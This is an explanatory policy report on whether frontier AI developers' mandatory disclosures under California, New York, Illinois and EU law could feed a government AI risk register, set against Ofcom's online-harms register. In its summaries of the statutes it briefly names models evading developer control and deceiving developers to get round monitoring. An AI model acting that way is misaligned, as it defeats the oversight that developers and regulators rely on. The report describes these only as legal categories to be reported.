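# Whether mandatory developer disclosures could supply a government frontier AI risk register

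## What is a government risk register, and what would one for frontier AI have to contain?

A risk register is a maintained list of hazards. For each hazard, it records the causes, the likelihood and severity of the harm, the safeguards against it, the evidence behind the entry and how confident the compilers are. Hospitals and construction firms keep them, and the British government publishes a national one for emergencies such as floods and pandemics. A frontier AI risk register would apply the same method to the most capable general-purpose AI models, built by a small number of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

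Frontier AI developers hold most of the knowledge such a register would need. They know what their newest models can do, how the models fail and how well the safeguards work. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report part of this. Whether a government could build an authoritative register from these reports depends on what the register has to contain, and deciding that requires some understanding of how companies make and test their models.

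### Models, compute, tests and safeguards

For its AI Safety Summit in 2023, the UK government defined frontier AI as models that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. The definition appears in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), a policy paper from what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The models it covers change as the technology advances, so a company cannot tell from the definition in advance whether a law based on it will apply.

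Legislators have therefore turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while a model learns from data. The US state laws draw the line at more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth as much. Engineers estimate the figure with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the American threshold. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N includes only those parameters.

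A developer can calculate a model's training compute before anyone tests the model, but compute is a poor measure of danger. Better data or training methods can give a small model the abilities of a larger one, and a finished model can gain abilities when its developer connects it to new tools or lets it work longer on each problem. A compute threshold can help identify which models should undergo a capability evaluation, in which testers set the model tasks and score the results. They may ask it to find and exploit a flaw in software, or to work out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because better instructions, better tools or more attempts might have produced a success.

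Safeguards are measures that keep a dangerous ability from doing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers), limit who gets access, watch accounts for misuse and protect the model's weights (the file of its parameters) against theft. For agents, which are AI systems that take actions on computers by themselves, they also try to confine the system to a closed environment. Testing a safeguard differs from testing a capability because the tester tries to get round it, as an attacker would. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to safeguard. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, describes them as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released.

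### A list of models is not yet a risk register

A model registry is narrower than a risk register, despite the similar name. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that national governments set up central databases of frontier models and require developers to register each model before releasing it to the public. An entry would identify the developer and give the model's size, its training compute, the amount, type and origin of its training data, a high-level description of its architecture and the hardware used. It would also cover security, monitoring after release and the results of the developer's own evaluations. Developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year, and those that failed to comply would be fined a percentage of their turnover. Companies that use frontier models would have to check that the models were registered.

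The proposal deliberately requires little of developers. They would mostly report information they already have, and registration would not require a licence or compliance with a safety standard. The government would get a reliable record of which models exist and who is responsible for them. McKernon and colleagues expect more, including a view of capabilities and risks, which the evaluation results in the entries would certainly help provide.

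Someone would still have to assess the risks. A registry can hold ten developers' test results without anyone having checked whether the tests were comparable or whether all ten models share a weakness. Although a company can complete its registry entry alone, it cannot do the same for a risk register entry, because the risk also depends on rival models, the people who might misuse them and defences elsewhere, and the company sees only some of this.

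### How Ofcom made a register by law

Britain already has a statutory risk register for a digital industry. Section 98 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to assess the harm that online services present itself. Its assessments must cover illegal content and criminal use on user-to-user services (such as social media and messaging), illegal content in search results, and harm to children of different ages. Ofcom must also identify which characteristics of a service affect these risks; characteristics under the Act include functionalities, user base, business model and governance. It must then publish its findings in a register, publish "risk profiles" for groups of services, and review the assessments and profiles from time to time to keep them up to date.

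The risk profiles connect the register to the companies. They are tables that link features of a service to the harms those features make more likely. Under the current guidance, Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2026), every company within the Act's scope must take account of the profiles when it assesses its own service. It must also give each of 18 kinds of illegal content a risk level, from negligible to high, based on likelihood and impact. If Ofcom makes a significant change to a relevant profile, the company must update its assessment. A company that fails in these duties can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

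Ofcom published the first register on 16 December 2024. According to the introduction in Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), the regulator drew on evidence gathered over four years, starting about three years before the Act became law. Staff reviewed thousands of sources from hundreds of organisations, including universities, police forces, charities, government bodies and the online services themselves. Ofcom also commissioned its own research. It published a draft in November 2023, received 199 responses, many with new evidence, and spent the following year analysing them and doing further research. The register covers more than 130 priority offences, grouped into 17 kinds of harm, with six further chapters on other offences.

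The companies' first statutory risk assessments were due by 16 March 2025, as the law firm HSF Kramer's *Online Safety Act Ofcom publishes Illegal Harms Codes of Practice* notes, three months after the register appeared. In that first round, then, information passed mainly from the regulator to the firms, although online services were among Ofcom's sources and could answer the consultation like anyone else. Ofcom formed its view before companies had to complete their own assessments. It began to collect those assessments in quantity afterwards, and in April 2026 it sent platforms legally binding notices for updated ones, as MLex's *Online platforms face July deadline for updated UK risk assessments* (2026) reported.

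Ofcom could work in this order because online crime leaves evidence outside the companies. Its research found that 87% of adult internet users had encountered a scam or fraud online, and that a quarter of those people had lost money. The children's charity NSPCC reported more than 7,000 police-recorded offences of sexual communication with a child in a single year. No comparable evidence exists for models that developers have not yet released, or for catastrophes that have not yet happened.

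The register's short passage on generative AI illustrates the difficulty. This was the subject closest to frontier AI, and Ofcom relied partly on what a developer had chosen to disclose, despite having four years of evidence. It reported that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 could produce advice encouraging self-harm, citing the model's system card, which is OpenAI's own published account of its testing. It cited the same document and a press article for chatbots that gave instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Ofcom explains in a footnote that it left some of these examples out of its detailed analysis because evidence on the technology was limited.

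Evidence accumulates in a risk register if someone keeps collecting it. Ofcom updated the register's chapter on suicide and self-harm with its June 2026 policy statement, *New priority offences*. The additions include research on AI chatbots.

### The UK's unpublished AI risk register

The British government has also had a register for AI since 2023. That autumn, DSIT set up a Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts, and asked it to develop and maintain the register. In February 2024 DSIT promised "targeted consultations on our cross-economy AI risk register" with regulators, academics, civil society and industry.

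Members of Parliament soon asked to see the register. In a written answer of 19 February 2024, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the department described an initial register that listed individual AI risks with their likelihood and impact. It confirmed a commitment to publish and announced a call for evidence from spring 2024. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), another answer of the same date on Parallel Parliament, adds that the team monitors the listed risks and finds an owner for each within government. A member then asked how many risks the register contained. The reply, also on Parallel Parliament, gave no number and repeated that publication would begin in the spring.

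The new government elected in July 2024 kept the register but dropped the date. In September, an MP asked whether ministers planned to introduce an AI risk register, and the minister, Feryal Clark, answered that one had existed since the previous year (Parallel Parliament). A question in the House of Lords that December also assumed that there was no register. Lord Vallance replied that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public on our understanding of AI risks", but he did not commit to publishing the register (Parallel Parliament).

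The register was still in use in February 2026, when the minister Dan Jarvis told the Commons that it covered the full spectrum of AI risks to the country, including scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government does not appear to have published a version since then. Later in 2026 it abolished DSIT and, according to the official page *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, split its responsibilities between two other departments and the Cabinet Office. It is unclear which of them now keeps the register.

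There may be good reasons to keep such a document confidential, since an entry describing a working route to a weapon could help someone build one. But confidentiality also prevents people outside government from challenging the AI register's analysis or seeing how much of it rests on developers' accounts. Ofcom's *The causes and impacts of online harms to children* records that more than 100 organisations and individuals commented on a published draft of its separate register of harms to children, and that some showed where the regulator's analysis conflicted with their own evidence. One visible source for the AI register is departments' own logs of AI risks, which the Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages them to keep and share with the central team. Those logs will mostly cover systems that civil servants use, and will contain little about an unreleased frontier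 model.

A government could keep the full register classified and publish a version of it. The National Risk Register, which Jarvis said already treats AI as a long-term "chronic" risk, is the public version of a classified assessment.

### What an entry would have to record

No law prescribes the format of a frontier AI register. DSIT's register and Ofcom's guidance both include likelihood and impact, but an entry on frontier AI needs several other fields too. The table sets out eight fields and shows how each might look for one hazard, an AI-assisted attack on a public service's computers.

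| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and pathway | The harm, and the steps that lead from a model to it | An attacker uses a model to find a flaw and break in, and benefit payments stop |
| Models concerned | Which models and versions, including open-weight models and those that developers use only internally | Every model that can carry out a key step of the attack |
| Capability level | What the models can do towards the harm when safeguards are off | Whether a model completes the whole attack or only helps with parts of it |
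| Likelihood | The chance of the harm over a stated period | The chance of a successful attack within two years |
| Severity | The scale of the harm if it happens | Days without service, people affected, cost of repair |
| Safeguards | Protections at the developer and elsewhere, with results of attempts to defeat them | Refusals and account checks at the developer; backups at the ministry |
| Evidence and confidence | Sources, who produced them, and how sure the assessors are | Test results and an incident investigation; moderate confidence |
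| Date of last review | When someone last reassessed the entry, and what should prompt the next review | Reviewed this month; again when a stronger model appears |

A register needs separate fields for capability and likelihood because a model can be very capable of something that seldom happens. For deliberate misuse, the expected number of successful attacks in a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that the model can carry through, the share that gets past the developer's safeguards and the share that gets past the victim's defences. In an invented example with 200 attempts, a model that can carry through half of them, safeguards that stop 90% and defences that stop 80%, the expected number is 200 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or two successful attacks a year. If the safeguards stop only 80%, the expected number doubles to four.

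So a modest error about safeguards can matter as much as a large change in the number of attackers. The calculation also combines factors a developer can test with factors it can't, such as the state of a ministry's defences. It doesn't work for loss of control, where there may be no attacker and no record of past attempts to count.

Official warnings rarely fill these fields. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the National Cyber Security Centre's position in late November 2026 was that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years. That gives a hazard and a period but no probability. The same report quotes a letter to the Prime Minister from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, which comes closer to what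 a register needs because it shows how confident AISI is in its findings. AISI wrote that "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found "no reliable evidence" that present safeguard techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

A register can inform the decision about which harms are acceptable, but its severity field can't determine the answer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says this decision belongs to a government accountable to Parliament, and it lists the lack of a definition of acceptable harm among the gaps in Britain's arrangements.

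Ofcom requires companies to carry out a further assessment before making any significant change to the design or operation of their service. That suggests a better trigger for reviewing a frontier AI register than a fixed schedule, which would miss a model released the week after a review. Reviewing "from time to time" may be enough for social media, but frontier models change too often for that.

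### Who found it out

An entry might state that a model's safeguards block nearly every request for help with a nerve agent. It matters how the government learned this. The finding is developer-reported if the company ran the test and sent in the result. It is reported and checked if an inspector or outside expert then went through the records or repeated the test. It is government-produced if a government team attacked the safeguards itself and recorded what happened.

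American controls on dangerous pathogens and toxins combine reporting with checking. Laboratories that hold the listed agents must register and describe their security, and, as McKernon and colleagues explain, inspections then confirm what they have disclosed. The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a similar combination for AI. His proposed guardrails for an international agreement include that developers should be open with governments and the public about risks, and that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks", in the wording of 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

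An inspector who has a company's test report can find out whether what it states is true. It is much harder to find out whether the report leaves out anything it should include, because the inspector has to suspect that something is missing before looking for it. A test that the company ran but never mentioned may stay unknown.

Evidence that a government produces itself avoids this dependence on the developer's account, but it is not always better. A developer's staff may work with a model for months with full access to its internals, so a government team with less time and access can miss an ability that the developer found. The government team also needs to get the model. Britain has no legislation on frontier AI safety, so AISI relies on voluntary cooperation, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that this guarantees neither access to new models before release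 nor disclosure of incidents. A register should therefore show who produced each piece of evidence and how confident the assessors are in it.

Developers' reports cost a government the least to obtain, and a legislature can require them without first building a testing laboratory. Can they replace checks and the government's own findings?

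## What must developers tell California, New York and Illinois?

Three American states have passed laws on the safety of frontier models. California passed the first in September 2025, and New York and Illinois adopted most of its wording. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common template. Developers publish some information, send some to a state office in confidence, and report certain incidents within days. California's law has applied since January 2026. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California has experience running such a system.

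### Which companies and which harms

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which lawyers usually call SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) distinguishes two groups of companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later rounds of training, so a company can pass this threshold by further training a model that started below it. A large frontier developer is one whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. All frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but only the large ones must explain how they manage risk.

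Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

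- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes risks from information already public in a similar form, and risks from lawful federal government activity. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model contributed materially. A fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

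Many hazards that a government would want in its register fall outside this definition. If fraudsters used a model to take $2,000 each from a million people, the loss would be $2 billion, but it might not count because it arose from many incidents. The condition about human oversight excludes even more. If a criminal gang used a model to find flaws in a benefits agency's computers and directed each step of the attack, the damage could reach billions of dollars without meeting the definition, because people supervised the model throughout. A developer might have excellent evidence of how much its model helps such gangs but no duty under SB 53 to report it.

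### What California makes developers publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. The developer must explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses models against them, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also describe its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased model weights, its response to incidents, its internal governance, the standards it draws on, how it revises the framework, and how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within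 30 days.

The framework covers a company's methods. For information on a particular model, the public has to rely on the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, supported languages, output types and intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. This resembles a model registry entry, but omits the training compute and data that the McKernon proposal asked for. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps they took under the framework. They may put all of this in a longer document such as a system card.

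Deployment here means making the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company can therefore use a new model internally for months, in its own research and coding, before it must publish a transparency report.

Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer initially decides what is necessary. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reasons for redacting it allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

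### What developers send to California in confidence

SB 53 separately requires large frontier developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. Developers must send it every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and communicate in writing. Cal OES doesn't have to approve the schedule, and the law doesn't prescribe the summary's length, format or contents.

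An earlier version of the bill would have made more of this public. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the concessions that the bill's supporters made to its opponents. One concession replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries. Companies may write more candidly for a few officials than in documents their competitors can read, but outside experts lose the chance to find mistakes.

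The other confidential channel is for incidents. Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
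- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind can occur before anyone suffers harm. If thieves copied the weights of a very dangerous model but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this limit was another of the concessions, made through amendments that narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. A register needs reports of near misses at least as much as reports of harm, because catastrophes are rare and a compiler who relies on them alone will learn very little. The wording also determined which 2026 incidents a developer had to report.

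An incident report must contain four items:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons why it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The list omits the model's name, the cause and any remedy, though a developer would struggle to describe an incident without naming the model. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report, so the findings of a two-month investigation might never reach Cal OES.

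When a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. That authority need not be Cal OES. Cal OES receives reports through a secure online portal, which is under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Developers use the portal to report incidents and submit internal-use summaries, and members of the public can also report incidents there.

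### False statements, penalties and employees

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their management of it. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. This sensibly protects a company that ran a careful test, reported the result and later turned out to be wrong. It also means that proving an error won't settle a case. The state will probably need to show what the company's staff knew at the time, and most of that evidence is inside the company.

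Only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% under the Online Safety Act. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report incidents, but face no civil penalty under this clause if they fail to do so.

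Employees may be a better safeguard against omissions, since they can know about a test the company never mentioned. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to address them. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

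Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The legislature removed the bill's protection for contractors before passing it. An engineer with other duties who hears about a hidden test isn't a covered employee either, although California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of violations.

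### What New York does differently

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections, according to the same comparison.

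California and New York impose almost the same duties to publish. The New York State Senate's *Section 1421* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California's SB 53 requires only a framework that "describes how". The words "in detail" could help New York officials reject a vague framework, if they choose to insist on them.

New York differs more on incidents. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that it has occurred or learn facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has. If engineers found strong evidence of an incident on Monday and their managers confirmed it the following week, the 72 hours would start on Monday. California's period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about the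 date. New York also has the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, and an early warning to the police does not replace the 72-hour report, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains.

Large developers also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the cost of running the system. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the statement to give the company's names and addresses, its principal owners and three contacts for official inquiries. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model passes to someone else. The state must publish a list of the companies that have filed, and can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected.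 The Act doesn't require the statement to name the company's models, so New York will not automatically have even a model registry. But the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which seems to let officials ask for the models' names as well.

That office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's Department of Financial Services. In September 2026 it made its first full-time appointment, naming Marc Gilman deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that other officials in the department were already working on the law and that the state promised more staff. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget provides $10.4 million for computer systems and staff. DIGIT's portal opened on 10 November 2026,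 and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The Paypers reports that a new state centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review their frameworks.

DIGIT can also change what developers must tell it. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets DIGIT make regulations and consider further reporting or publication requirements, including requirements to provide information after a critical safety incident. New York could use such a rule to obtain the findings of a long investigation, which California may never receive. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable general power.

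Both states may let developers comply with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own, if state officials formally designate the federal rule. California can designate a rule under which it would receive no reports, so its record of incidents could stop growing even while developers complied fully. New York would still require developers to send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when they file it.

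### Illinois adds an outside auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes a significant step beyond the California and New York laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. California's bill once also had an audit requirement, due to start in 2030, but legislators removed it.

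The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, explains how the audit would work. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of working with specialists in frontier model safety. It sees all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.

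The audit would be the first regular check in any of the three states on what developers disclose. Without it, a state would have to rely on the company's account unless an employee came forward or the Attorney General investigated. The auditor would examine whether the company complied with one section of the bill and with its own framework, but need not judge how dangerous the model is. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the auditor would review incident handling mainly by checking it against the framework. The developer would send the state a redacted copy of the audit report, and officials who asked to see the report would also be entitled only to a redacted version.

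In other respects Illinois mostly follows New York. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The law also protects whistleblowers, as California's does. Maximum penalties match New York's, and only the Attorney General can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

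| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; some duties from 2028 |
| Office that receives reports | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 |
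| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another schedule DIGIT agrees to | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule, apparently with the agency's agreement |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
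| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| First annual report by the state | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Minimum risk assessment | None | None | None |

### No state requires a minimum assessment

A duty to summarise assessments produces no information if a developer makes none. SB 53 requires a summary of "any" assessment of internal use, but it does not require an assessment every quarter. The transparency report must summarise the assessments that the developer conducted under its own framework. New York and Illinois use the same language. None of the three laws specifies a test that every large developer must run, a hazard it must test for each time, or how much effort it must make. The California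 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and simply has developers explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

The obligation to assess comes indirectly, through the framework, because a large developer must follow what it has published. One company might promise monthly tests of whether its internal models can evade monitoring, while another promises a review by senior staff "when appropriate". Both could comply fully, yet Cal OES would receive a detailed summary every quarter from the first and perhaps nothing for a year from the second. Because the state can enforce these promises, a cautious company has a reason to promise less.

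A company probably has to promise something. Its framework must describe its approach to assessing dangerous capabilities and internal use, and a court might find that a company with no assessments didn't really have a framework. Customers and investors may also expect serious testing. But the company still decides which hazards to test for, and how thoroughly and how often. A register compiled from the results could show one model as riskier than another only because its developer had tested it more thoroughly.

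New York's original Act did contain a minimum. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a requirement to test a frontier model before deployment for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Under the wording that CounselStack reproduces, developers could not deploy a model if the risk was unreasonable. The Act never specified how much risk was unreasonable, and companies would no doubt have argued about it, but they would have had to run the tests. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, repealed the whole article and replaced it with text modelled on California's.

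DIGIT could recover part of this through its power to make regulations. It might require every large developer to state each quarter which hazards it assessed and which it did not, and to say so if it assessed none. Officials could then distinguish a company that found no danger from one that never looked. DIGIT's authority to order a company to run tests is much less clear, because its express power to add requirements concerns reporting and publication. The Illinois audit won't fill the gap either, because a company can pass by faithfully following a thin framework.

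### Who may see the internal-use summaries

The internal-use summaries could be the most valuable documents for a register because they may describe models that nobody outside the company has used. However, all three states exempt these summaries and incident reports from public-records requests, so journalists and researchers can't get them that way.

In California, Cal OES must restrict access to the internal-use summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". SB 53 lets Cal OES or the Attorney General pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The clause does not expressly forbid Cal OES to share the summaries, but it doesn't mention them either. That omission, together with the need-to-know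 rule, suggests that legislators meant the summaries to stay within Cal OES. The Senate's version of the Illinois bill follows the same pattern, except that it also lets the Attorney General's staff read the summaries if they need to.

New York's law allows more sharing with other governments. DIGIT must limit access to authorised staff, but it may send the summaries and incident reports to "other governmental entities". In deciding whether to do so, it can consider the severity of an incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate, and it must consider sending the documents to the state's Attorney General. The documents remain exempt from public disclosure after DIGIT shares them. A federal agency compiling a register could therefore receive New York's summaries if DIGIT agreed. It is uncertain whether a foreign government could, because the Act doesn't define "other governmental entities".

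New York's timetable is firmer. The Department of Financial Services has told developers to file within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review. If the first filing covers the first quarter of 2027, it will be due by 30 April.

Other governments can count on receiving less information. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send California's legislature and governor an annual report containing anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on whistleblower disclosures. New York and Illinois will add their own observations on frontier model safety and recommend changes to the law. None of the states has to include the internal-use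 summaries in its reports, and readers of the incident figures may be unable to tell which companies or models were involved.

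## What must developers tell the European Commission?

The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and assess their risks, which none of the three American laws does directly. But developers don't have to send most of the results to anyone until officials ask. Companies that have signed a voluntary code of practice have promised to send much more, so a European risk register would depend heavily on that code.

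The information goes to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and in practice to its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

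### Which models pose systemic risk

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products and services that other companies build on a model.

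This definition is much broader than California's "catastrophic risk" because it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It would probably cover the criminal gang that directs each step of an attack on a benefits agency. The Commission's list of such risks includes manipulation of people and threats to their fundamental rights, as well as cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

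A model belongs to the category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes slightly more than that. The threshold may change, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described it in May 2026 as "currently under review".

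The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria include how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use.

In its answers to frequently asked questions, the European Commission treats all versions that a company develops from the same large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as a single model. A company could release three products under new names, each more capable because of further training, and notify the Commission only once. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission accepts that this grace period may cover a version released now. Outsiders may be unable to tell which releases qualify, because that can depend on unpublished details of the training.

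### Notification can come before a model is finished

Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's consolidated text, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate a model's compute before they start a large pre-training run, since they have to reserve the computers in advance. So it could learn of a model months before release, whereas California's transparency report may appear only on the day of deployment.

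An early notification won't contain much about danger, however. It must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, and an estimate of compute may be enough because the presumption rests on compute. The company may not yet have a finished model to test.

The company can send more information if it wants to contest the classification, such as evidence that the model's capabilities fall short of the most advanced ones. It generally can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission asks whether the model would pose systemic risk without them. The duties for systemic-risk models apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission may therefore receive more early evidence about a model whose developer denies that it poses systemic risk than about one whose developer accepts that it does.

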